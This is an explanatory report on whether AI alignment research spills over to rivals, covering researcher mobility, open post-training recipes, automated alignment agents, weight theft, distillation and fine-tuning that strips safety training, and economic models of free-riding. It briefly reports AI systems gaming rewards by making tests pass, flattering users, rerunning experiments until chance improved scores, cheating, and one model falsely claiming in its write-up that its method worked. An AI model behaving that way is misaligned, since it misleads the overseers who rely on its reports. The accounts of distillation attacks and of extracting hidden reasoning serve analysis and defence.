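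Another skill is noticing when a model is gaming its reward, which means getting a high score without doing what its trainers wanted. In March 2025, OpenAI described a model that had learned during training to make programming tests pass without writing the code those tests were meant to check. This looks the same as real progress on a chart of the scores. An experienced researcher may become suspicious when the scores rise too fast, and read the model's answers to find out why.

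Researchers also have to judge which odd behaviour matters. Before OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they couldn't quantify this in a way that outweighed the good results from formal tests and a trial with users. OpenAI released the update, then withdrew it within days because the model flattered people and agreed with almost anything.

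Some know-how stays unwritten because writing it up takes time. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a partly speculative essay based on conversations with current and former employees of AI companies, suggests that researchers often don't write up small process improvements, even though these may add up to meaningful progress.

### Open post-training recipes

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, has tried to put post-training know-how into a form that others can download. In November 2024 it released Tülu 3, a family of models built on Meta's Llama 3.1, together with the training data, the code and the tests. The recipe has three main stages:

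1. The model learns to imitate nearly a million examples of good answers.
2. It learns from roughly 300,000 pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other.
3. It practises on tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and gets a reward only for correct ones.

On the tests Ai2 had chosen, the Tülu 3 models scored higher on average than the versions of Llama 3.1 that Meta had post-trained itself and released only four months earlier. Ai2 used a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to judge many of the answers, but it had no access to Meta's training data or to the team's experience. In general-purpose post-training, then, Meta's unwritten know-how didn't give it much of a lead.

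Released code also contains some knowledge that a paper would leave out. The circuit diagram of the TEA laser omitted the length of a wire, but a training script contains every setting, including those its developers never realized were important. Anyone who runs the same script on the same data and base model should get about the same result.

The hard part is adapting the recipe to a different model. Ai2 used the Tülu 3 recipe that same month on its own OLMo 2 models. After the third stage, the 13-billion-parameter version did worse at mathematics than an earlier development version, so the researchers added two more rounds of training on mathematics problems, which the recipe didn't call for. They had to compare the two versions, decide that the drop mattered and guess at a remedy.

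In November 2025 Ai2 went further with Olmo 3, releasing intermediate versions of the model as well as the data for each stage of training. Others can now see how the model changed during training, but they can learn much less about the ideas Ai2 tried and dropped. These recipes also deal mainly with making a model useful and having it refuse harmful requests, so they offer little help to a developer that wants to know whether a very capable model is hiding something.

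### Whose private good?

Know-how is closer to a private good than anything else alignment research produces, because using or teaching it takes people's hours, which are rival. Collins shows how much of laser researchers' time teaching could take. The British laboratory that taught most of the others became harder to approach as enquiries increased. One of the laser's inventors reported that demand for talks and conference appearances had halted its development for a full year, in which he travelled 86,000 miles.

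While a company employs safety researchers, it can keep rivals from using their time. But the researchers own their skills, and can take them to another employer or ask for a raise.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developer A spends $3 million on failed training runs, and one of its researchers learns from them what to avoid. Developer B hires the researcher and saves $2 million on similar failures. If B pays only an ordinary salary, the spillover share is 2/3 (about 0.67). If other companies also want the researcher and B has to pay $1.5 million extra, B gets only $0.5 million of the benefit for free, and the spillover share drops to 0.5/3 (about 0.17). A gets nothing in either case. Competition for staff can therefore remove most of B's free benefit without giving A any more reason to pay for the experience, because the extra money goes to the researcher.

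### When researchers move

Safety researchers change employers often, and several prominent ones have moved between direct competitors:

- Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left in May 2024 and joined Anthropic within two weeks to work on similar problems.
- John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led much of its post-training, moved to Anthropic in August 2024. He left after about six months for a new company, Thinking Machines Lab.
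- Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI research on how its models should respond to users in emotional distress, joined Anthropic's alignment team in January 2026.
- Dylan Scandinaro went the other way in February 2026, from Anthropic to OpenAI, to run its work on preparing for severe risks.

Outsiders can't tell how much useful know-how went with them, but some surely did, since companies hire senior researchers largely for their experience. Knowledge also spreads without anybody changing jobs. A former OpenAI employee quoted in *On closed-door AI safety research* said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". Friendships also spread information about the TEA laser. One North American laboratory got its information because one of its members had been best man at the wedding of somebody who worked at the source.

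California law makes such moves easy. An 1872 statute voids nearly all non-compete clauses, which forbid employees to work for a competitor after they leave. Since January 2024, it has applied no matter where the employee signed the contract. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so a researcher can resign from one and start at the other almost immediately.

Trade-secret law still bars researchers from taking files to a new employer or passing on a secret training method from memory. But general skill and experience don't count as trade secrets. California courts have also refused to stop someone from taking a new job merely because it would inevitably draw on the old employer's secrets. A company therefore has some protection for secrets it can identify, but hardly any for a researcher's sense of when a training run looks wrong.

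Employers in Britain can delay a departing employee's move to a rival for longer. Contracts for senior staff often require several months' notice, during which the employer can put the employee on garden leave, at home on full pay. British courts also enforce non-compete clauses that go no further than is reasonably necessary to protect the business. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used such clauses to keep some staff in Britain from joining competitors for up to a year. In November 2025 the British government published options for limiting or banning these clauses.

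If a researcher spends a year on garden leave before joining a rival, what they knew about the quirks of a particular model will be mostly obsolete by the time they arrive, though good judgement should last longer. The leave also slows safety work if it keeps an experienced alignment researcher idle for the year.

### Can AI agents rebuild know-how?

If a rival's AI agents can try hundreds of training methods in a few days, the rival may no longer need to hire anybody. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested such agents on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes at a time. A separate program scored the results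 on public tests, and the agents could see one another's results but not the test questions.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. On all seven problems for which they proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips for training, so a team of five would have spent

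5 × 6.4 × $4 = $128

by that point. One researcher cost $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for a single idea.

Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison, because the agents could learn from each attempt and their final score was the best of roughly 150, while the researchers never saw how their ideas did. The agents also relied heavily on published work. In the runs on sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed one approach that builds on a 2023 paper, and they did worse in a run without the literature review. This is good evidence that agents can quickly turn public knowledge into working methods, but weak evidence that they can recover what a company has kept to itself.

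Another experiment was closer to a company's real work. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% for alignment, against 72% for the model Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The seven-point gap may understate what Anthropic's know-how added, because the early version had already had some alignment training and Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score. The audit also covered only the ten known problems, so it would have missed anything else that Anthropic's researchers had learned to fix.

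*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported much worse results on a harder task. The research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a post-training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. The agents had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access, but each could use 3,000 hours on a GPU, the type of chip used for training. The technique from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance, although the model claimed in its write-up that it had.

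Newer models that had probably memorised the paper did better but still fell short of the original result. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the text. Like the physicists who tried to build a laser from articles, the models had the explanation but couldn't get the same performance. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, not just having them, remains a bottleneck.

The two studies suggest very different lead times. If a problem has a good public test and methods can be checked with a quick experiment, a company that keeps its method secret may be only days ahead of any rival with agents. But thousands of GPU-hours of searching would not have uncovered a method like SDPO. SDPO is a general training technique, not a safety method, but the same probably holds for alignment methods that take a research team many months to develop.

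These lead times are likely to shrink as models improve. In a small pilot reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people worked on speeding up a training script with help from either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what the others achieved in eight.

Agents have not made it easy to judge whether a result is real. Both of Epoch's agents repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of their agents' attempts, mostly of the same kind. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a worse outcome in research that is hard to check, where agents and humans could both miss systematic errors and become confident in an unsafe model. A rival that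 replaces an experienced team with agents may get the methods but lack the people who would have noticed such errors.

### The five questions for know-how

1. Can a rival get it without consent? It doesn't need the company's consent, because it can legally hire the researchers, but it does need theirs. It can't legally take the company's files or trade secrets.

2. What does copying or rebuilding cost? There is no file to copy. Hiring costs a salary, which competition can push up to nearly what the know-how is worth. Rebuilding means paying for one's own failed runs, and agents make this cheap mainly for problems with good public tests.

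3. How long does the lead last? It can end within weeks of a resignation in California, or after as much as a year in Britain. If nobody leaves, it lasts until a rival has learned the same lessons. For general post-training, Ai2 needed about four months to overtake Meta on its chosen tests.

4. Does wider use lower its worth? The skill works just as well when more people have it. The hours of the people who have it are rival.

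5. Does it work on another developer's model? Judgement and habits of checking mostly do. Exact settings and data mixtures often need changes, as they did when Ai2 moved from Llama to its own models.

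## Safety-tuned model weights

A language model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns a message into an answer. Safety training changes these numbers rather than adding a separate part to the model. One file then contains both the ability to write software and the habit of refusing to write malware, so nobody can sell, steal or give away the habit without the ability.

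A developer might be glad if its rivals' models were as safe as its own, since an accident with any company's model could hurt everyone. But the result of its safety training is in the model's weights, so the developer can't share it without also giving away its product.

### Why the safety part doesn't come out

Models from different companies usually differ in the number and arrangement of their weights, so a weight in one model has no counterpart in another. Even in two models of the same design, weights in the same position end up with different functions if training starts from different random values.

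Developers can transfer some safety from one version of a model to another. In 2024, Rishabh Bhardwaj and colleagues subtracted the weights of an unsafe version of a model from those of a safe version. They added the difference to other versions of the same model that had lost some of their safety in later training, and those versions then gave fewer harmful answers. A rival can't use this difference to make a model with a different origin safer.

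### Closed weights

Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access to the models. For customers, a closed model is a club good, because one more customer doesn't wear out the weights and the company can refuse anyone. Anthropic, for example, doesn't sell Claude in China. The computing behind each answer is a rival good, as it is for a classifier. Customers benefit from the safety training in every answer, but a competitor that wants the model itself has to steal the weights or imitate the model from the outside.

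Someone who steals the weights gets all of the model's safety behavior along with its abilities, so the spillover share is 1 for both. The thief can then remove the safety behavior with further training, and doesn't get the separate classifiers that the developer runs alongside the model.

The standard study of this risk is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND published in 2024. They described 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the network. They also defined five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the most capable states. They advised developers to keep fewer copies of the weights and give fewer people access to them. They concluded that stopping the most capable attackers would take much more investment over several years.

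Large weight files are harder to steal when the developer limits how fast data can leave its computers. If a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, and the limit is 2 gigabytes an hour, a thief would need 500 hours, or about three weeks, to get the whole file out. Anthropic introduced a limit of this kind in May 2025, but its policy didn't promise protection against state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

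The best-known leaks of model weights so far involved people who had permission to use them. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted them on a public forum. In 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model.

### Distillation

A rival can also copy much of what a model does without seeing its weights, by training its own model on that model's answers. This is called distillation. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but their terms of service forbid competitors from using their models' answers this way.

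In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of doing so through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | using tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
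| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and using tools |

DeepSeek's requests for grades matter for alignment research because they made Claude act as a reward model. Anthropic doesn't release its reward models, but some of the judgement it has trained into Claude could have reached DeepSeek's models through the grades. MiniMax's campaign shows how short a lead can be, since MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

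Later accusations involved larger numbers. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reported that Alibaba had exceeded the other three combined. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* cites 151 million queries. OpenAI had told Congress in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work, according to the Taipei Times (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The operators had manipulated the models into reproducing it, without breaking into anything.

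The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI support the accusations in a joint advisory from September 2026. They name six Chinese companies and call distillation the core of those companies' development strategy.

Large-scale copying very probably took place, but the details are less certain because the companies making the accusations have a commercial interest in them and most of the evidence is private. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI linked part of the September campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence. The government advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, which can't be right because Anthropic released that model in September 2025. A count of exchanges also doesn't measure how much of a rival's progress came from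 them.

Developers can make distillation harder. OpenAI shows users a summary of a model's reasoning and hides the exact text, because in its tests student models learned more about cybersecurity from the exact text. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in another OpenAI test, attacks meant to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that customers need to read the reasoning to notice when an automated process is going wrong, so hiding it also has a safety downside.

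OpenAI also bans thousands or even tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to the Chinese news report *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (新智元, 2026). But resellers replace banned accounts with new ones, and one network that Anthropic found managed more than 20,000 accounts at once. Rivals may also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. This is harder to stop than direct attacks, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). Some developers now share warning signs with one another.

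### Does safety travel with ability?

Anthropic argues that models built by illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. It offers no measurements, and it has an interest in making this argument because it wants governments to treat a commercial problem as a security problem. The argument is still plausible, because a rival chooses which answers to collect. The advisory's list of what DeepSeek copied includes legal work, creative writing and running agents, but not refusals of harmful requests.

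Few studies directly test whether a student model picks up its teacher's safe behaviour. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that researchers usually check only whether the student has learned the teacher's skills. One exception, *aiXamine* (2026), compared two open models, from the Llama and Qwen families, with versions that DeepSeek had trained on the answers of its reasoning model R1. The distilled versions had almost no resistance to attacks. A different distillation method reduced resistance only moderately.

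However, DeepSeek's R1 itself refused none of the 50 harmful requests that researchers at Cisco tried on it in January 2025. It was therefore a poor teacher of safety, and the low scores of models distilled from it don't show how a model distilled from Claude would score.

A rival that wants safe behaviour can ask for it directly, by sending harmful requests and training its model on the refusals. The results are mixed:

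- *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes training three small open models on refusals that OpenAI's o1-mini wrote for about 28,000 harmful requests in many languages. As the title indicates, the models became less safe.
- In an experiment reported in *ThinkSafe* (2026), one of DeepSeek's distilled models gained 25.3% in safety from training on a Qwen model's data. But whenever the researchers trained one family of models on another's answers, reasoning got worse.
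- *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that students' safety depended on which model had taught them, but not in proportion to the teacher's size or ability.

Safety and ability can therefore have very different spillover shares, even when they come from the same model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A's model solves 80% of a set of programming problems and refuses 98% of harmful requests. B's model starts at 60% and 70%. After training on A's programming answers, it solves 72% of the problems and still refuses 70% of the requests. Then

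β for ability = (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6

β for safety = (70 − 70) / (98 − 70) = 0

If the new training also damages B's safety training and refusals fall to 50%, B loses some of its own safety work without benefiting from A's.

These figures cover only refusals. Other good behaviors, such as admitting uncertainty, appear in ordinary answers, so a rival may copy some of them without trying to.

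### Subliminal learning

A student model can also pick up traits from its teacher that don't show in the teacher's answers. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that might hint at owls and trained another copy of the same model on the numbers. The copy began to name owls as its favourite animal, an effect the team called subliminal learning. The effect generally failed to appear when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggested that hidden traits pass only between models with a shared origin.

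Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Telling a model to love cats has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed set of numbers, a steering vector, to its internal activations. The vector also slightly changes which numbers the model writes when it continues a number sequence. A student model trained on those sequences learns a similar vector, which makes it love cats too if it is a copy of the same model. Other models represent cats differently. Blank and colleagues found that adding OLMo's own vectors to OLMo made it no better at predicting what Qwen wrote under the corresponding instructions.

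A shared origin now seems to help a great deal without being strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students on number sequences and compared them with control students, whose teachers had no special preference. They counted the students that liked the teacher's animal more than every control did:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among these, in percentage points |
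|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

By chance alone, more than about 4% of the students in the last row would rarely rank above every control. The effect between families is therefore real but small. The models are tiny and the trait is a preference for an animal. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) leaves closed frontier models and distillation between different models to future work.

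Unsafe habits can spread in a similar way. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment in which students distilled from a teacher agent that tended to delete things did the same in 35.5% of cases, compared with 1.2% for the baseline. The students' rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% between training runs. Teacher and student were the same size.

A developer that distils its own large model into a smaller, related model may pass on hidden traits, good and bad. These traits transfer much less to a rival's unrelated model, so distillation probably gives rivals a closed model's abilities faster than its safety.

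### Open weights

Some developers publish their weights. OpenAI released the weights of two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first open language models since GPT-2. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot regularly release theirs. Like a published method, open weights are a public good, although people still need chips to run them.

Distillation can also turn part of a closed model into a public good. According to the American agencies, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Moonshot then released K3's weights. According to Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, the release brought a year of unresolved policy arguments to a head. If the agencies are right, anyone can now download some of the ability that Anthropic sells only to customers it accepts.

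### Training the safety away

Anyone with a model's weights can train it further, and a small amount of training on harmful examples removes most refusals. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues did this to a commercial OpenAI model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than a dollar. Another group did it to the largest Llama 2 model for under $200, and the model kept its general abilities. Qi and colleagues also found that training on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safety somewhat, so users may do this by accident.

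A company that offers customisation as a service can check the training data and test the result, but it can do neither when someone customises a downloaded model. Partly for this reason, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that the risks of open-sourcing some future models may outweigh the benefits.

In 2024, Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make models' safeguards harder to remove by training the models against simulated attacks. The models withstood many later attacks, but Qi and others then showed that small changes to an attack could defeat such defences.

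Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model has worked better than earlier safeguards. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to biological weapons from a model's original training text. The model then resisted training on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such material, far more than the earlier methods could withstand. But it could still use dangerous information supplied in the conversation. The method also suits facts better than attitudes, since a developer can't make a model honest by leaving documents out.

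OpenAI assumed that people would remove the safeguards from gpt-oss. Before releasing it, OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. It still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model already on sale, and OpenAI released it. This approach works only while the open model isn't too dangerous without its safety training.

### Why the safety part is less durable

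Each holder of an open model controls their own copy. They benefit from its capabilities and from safety training that protects them, such as training against inventing facts, so they have reason to keep both. Training to refuse harmful requests mainly protects other people, and someone who wants to write malware gains by removing it.

If a million people download a model and only one in 100,000 wants to remove the refusals, that is still ten people. Any one of them can post the altered weights online, where others who want an unsafe version can download it without knowing how to make one. Many such versions of popular open models are available, often labeled "uncensored". The altered weights are as much a public good, in the economic sense, as the original weights.

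Safety training in an open model continues to benefit honest users for as long as the weights file exists, but it may protect against deliberate misuse only until one person makes the effort to remove it.

### A small firm that keeps the safety training

A hypothetical firm with twelve employees sells an assistant for letting agents. It builds the product on an open model, keeps the model's safety training, and spends nothing on alignment research. Training a model to the same standard of safety would cost the firm $2 million, twice its annual revenue. These numbers are also invented.

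A firm that builds a product on an open safety-tuned model uses research that others paid for. It isn't clearly free-riding if it would otherwise have paid for a closed model or dropped the product, because it would have done no alignment research in either case, so the open model didn't reduce its investment. A large developer would be free-riding if it closed its safety team because a rival's open model was good enough.

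The small firm does not appear to harm anyone. The model's developer chose to release it and still has its own copy of the weights. A developer that keeps its weights private may lose a customer, but only as any seller does when someone offers a free alternative. The public is better off than if the firm had used a model with no safety training.

The firm could do harm by accident if training the model on rental contracts weakened its refusals. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) describes a way to restore them, using the original model as a teacher for harmful requests and the specialised version as a teacher for the firm's own tasks. *SafeSteer* (2026) reports good results with only 100 training samples, though not yet on larger models. Safety training is thus easy to remove and fairly easy to restore, at least for a holder who wants it back. The firm first has to notice the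 damage, which it can test for with free tools such as Inspect.

### The five questions for weights

| | Closed weights | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Can a rival get it without consent? | It can get the file only by theft or a leak. It can imitate much of the ability through the paid service, in breach of the terms. | It doesn't need to, because the developer has published the file. |
| What does copying or rebuilding cost? | Copying a stolen file costs almost nothing. Distillation is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently, but doesn't reliably bring the safety. | Copying costs almost nothing. So does removing the refusals. |
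| How long does the lead last? | For the file, until somebody steals it. For the ability, it can be short, since a rival can start collecting answers on the day of release. | It ends on release. |
| Does wider use lower its worth? | No, though each answer takes up chips. | Not for ability. For safety it can, because every extra holder is another person who might publish a version without refusals. |
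| Does it work on another developer's model? | No. The safety training is part of the model, and only close relatives can take over some of it. | The same is true, but another developer can adopt the whole model and build on it. |

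## Free-riding at different degrees of excludability

The usual case for expecting too little alignment research has five steps:

1. An alignment research output is non-rival, so any number of developers can use it.
2. Its maker can't keep rivals from using it.
3. Rivals can use it at little cost.
4. Rivals that use it spend less on research of their own.
5. Developers therefore produce too little alignment research between them.

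Each step holds for some outputs and fails for others.

### Where the argument breaks down

Researchers' hours and public tests are rival, so the first step of the argument doesn't hold for them. Paying for more tests helps only briefly, because the new ones also lose their value once developers train on them.

Developers can also keep much of their work from rivals, including private classifiers, closed weights and, at least for a while, unpublished training methods.

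Even published work is often expensive to use. Meta got the idea of human feedback for free but had to collect more than a million comparisons to use it. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, explain such costs more generally by arguing that firms do research partly to learn from other people's research. Aghion and Jaravel (2015), in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, go further and write that a firm can exploit its competitors' knowledge only by doing its own research.

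If that is right, free knowledge doesn't always make rivals spend less. Cohen and Levinthal showed that leakage within an industry can increase total research, because a firm that can learn more from its rivals has more reason to employ people who understand their work. A developer with no interpretability researchers would get little out of a paper on what neurons do. This reasoning applies much less to outputs that work as soon as someone downloads them. Apollo Research replaced its own testing framework with Inspect and didn't need a framework team to do so.

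The economist Marco Ceccagnoli used the 1994 survey of American manufacturers that Cohen, Nelson and Walsh analysed to test how imitation affects firms' research. Imitation by rivals that also innovate discouraged a firm's research, but less so where a larger share of its rivals did not innovate. None of the industries surveyed resembles AI very closely.

Free-riding also doesn't necessarily mean that developers produce too little research. Apollo's decision saved months of duplicated work without making anyone less safe. But developers may do too little even if nothing leaks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many of the harms fall on third parties, such as the victims of faked intimate images, so a company has less reason to pay for research that would prevent them.

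There is little direct evidence on the amount of research. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 AI safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%) at the venues it covers. The number of papers grew fast, but these counts don't show how many would be enough. In a survey that Trout cites, 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. Their support was stronger when the question didn't mention everyday problems such as biased decisions, and Trout takes this as a sign that developers neglect catastrophic risks in particular.

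### The 1988 model

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) provides a standard economic model of how leakage affects research. Two firms first choose how much research to do, then how much of a product to make. Each unit of a firm's research lowers its own production cost per item by 1 and its rival's by β, the spillover share.

The product sells at a price of a − bQ, where Q is the two firms' combined output. Each item costs A to make before any research, and x units of research cost γx²/2. If the firms choose their research separately, each does

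x = (a − A)(2 − β) / (4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β))

and if they choose it jointly but still compete for customers, each does

x = (a − A)(1 + β) / (4.5bγ − (1 + β)²)

The second formula is the first with 1 + β in place of 2 − β. Firms that choose jointly therefore do more research when 1 + β is larger than 2 − β, that is, when β is above 0.5.

The threshold comes from the competition for sales. In this model, a firm's own cost affects its sales twice as much as its rival's cost does. When firm 1 does one more unit of research, firm 2's cost falls by β, which helps firm 2 in proportion to 2β, and firm 1's cost falls by 1, which hurts firm 2 in proportion to 1. Firm 2 therefore gains on balance if β is above 0.5 and loses if β is below 0.5. Firm 1 ignores this effect when it decides alone but counts it when the two decide together, so joint decisions lead to more research in the first case and less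 in the second. Either way, the firms do less research than would be best for society.

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990), in a published erratum, corrected one of their rankings for low spillovers and suggested what determines β. Generic research at an early stage should leak more than specific, applied development, and research should also leak more between firms with standardised products. Alignment research seems to fit the first suggestion. A general idea such as training on human feedback spread to everyone, while a reward model fitted to one company's model is hard for anybody else to use.

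### Three developers

A model in the same tradition can show what leakage does to safety. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Three developers each do x units of safety research at a cost of x²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. What a developer can use is its safety knowledge, s:

s = own x + β × the others' x

A developer with s units of safety knowledge values them at 12s − s²/2. The first unit is worth about 12, and each later unit is worth less, until another unit adds nothing at s = 12. The developer also loses d for every unit that a rival has, because a rival with a safer model wins some of its customers.

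A developer that considers doing one more unit of research has three things to weigh. Its own knowledge rises by 1, which is worth 12 − s. The knowledge of each of its two rivals rises by β, which costs it 2dβ in lost sales. The research itself costs x, since that is how fast x²/2 grows. The developer stops when the benefit no longer exceeds the costs:

12 − s − 2dβ = x

The three are alike, so they do the same amount of research and s = (1 + 2β)x. Putting that into the equation gives

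x = (12 − 2dβ) / (2 + 2β)

It is also possible to work out what the three would choose together if a rival's safety cost them nothing (d = 0). One more unit of research then raises the three developers' knowledge by 1 + 2β in total, so they stop when (1 + 2β)(12 − s) = x. The results are as follows:

| | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research per developer, d = 0 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Safety knowledge per developer, d = 0 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
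| Safety knowledge if they choose together, d = 0 | 6 | 9.6 | 10.8 |
| Research per developer, d = 3 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Safety knowledge per developer, d = 3 | 6 | 6 | 4.5 |

In this model, full sharing (d = 0) leads developers to free-ride, which halves each one's research from 6 units to 3. But each developer ends up with 9 units of knowledge, because it can use its rivals' 6 as well as its own 3, so all three developers' AI models are safer than they would be under secrecy. If the developers chose together, each would do 3.6 units, so free-riding leaves research a sixth below that level. This shortfall is a reason to fund more research rather than to keep research secret.

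### When a safer rival takes customers

The result reverses if developers lose enough business to safer rivals. With d = 3 and full sharing, each unit of research gives each of two rivals a unit of knowledge and costs the developer 6 in lost sales. Developers cut their research to 1.5 units. Their knowledge falls to 4.5, below the 6 they would have had under secrecy, so a rule that compelled them to share would make their models less safe.

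The turning point is easy to find. Under secrecy, s is 6 whatever the value of d, since nothing a developer learns reaches its rivals. Under full sharing,

s = 3 × (12 − 2d) / 4 = 9 − 1.5d

which is above 6 only if d is below 2. With d = 3, safety is highest when a little leaks: s peaks at about 6.3 when β is near 0.22. A developer that publishes an idea but keeps the data might be somewhere around there, though the gain over complete secrecy is small.

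Each developer's profit, however, rises from 0 under secrecy to 15.75 under full sharing when d = 3, because the developer spends less on research and loses fewer sales to safer rivals. Developers could therefore welcome a sharing rule that makes everyone's models less safe, and their support for a sharing rule is weak evidence that it would improve safety.

Like the 1988 model, which has a threshold of 0.5, this model has a value of β above which developers do more research if they choose the amount together than if they choose separately. That threshold is 0 when d = 0 and about 0.79 when d = 3. When d = 3 and nothing leaks, developers that choose together do 3 units each instead of 6, because their agreement is then mostly to stop competing over safety.

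The value of d can be negative. Trout argues that AI developers share a reputation, so one company's accident could turn customers and regulators against all of them. In that case, each developer gains when a rival's model becomes safer. With d = −1, full sharing gives 10.5 units of knowledge instead of 9. Nobody has measured d for any alignment output. It is probably well above 0 for a method that makes an assistant noticeably more reliable, and close to or below 0 for one that prevents a rare disaster.

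### What the illustration leaves out

The model adds up the developers' research as if their discoveries never overlapped. The work on single neurons in 2026 suggests that they often do. If all three developers would have found the same 6 units anyway, sharing adds nothing to what each knows, and the figure of 9 is too high.

The model also includes only the value of safety to developers. Suppose the public gains a further 6 from every unit of a developer's safety knowledge. Under secrecy, the best amount of research for everybody is then 9 units per developer, where 18 − s equals x, but developers still stop at 6. Secrecy prevents free-riding on the technique, but developers still do too little research because they ignore the public's gain.

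The three developers in the illustration are identical, but real developers differ. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models a race between two states, a leader and a laggard. It finds that when the two are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up. Sharing could then matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on who receives what. The illustration also holds β fixed, although a developer partly sets its own β by deciding what to publish.

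The model leaves out time, which is central to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In that paper, two firms decide at each moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate that neither can change. The danger depends on how far the leading firm gets ahead of what is safe. The firms don't pay for safety research, so they can't free-ride on it, but they may still race. More safety research wouldn't be enough if developers responded to it by going faster.

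### Capability findings and safety findings

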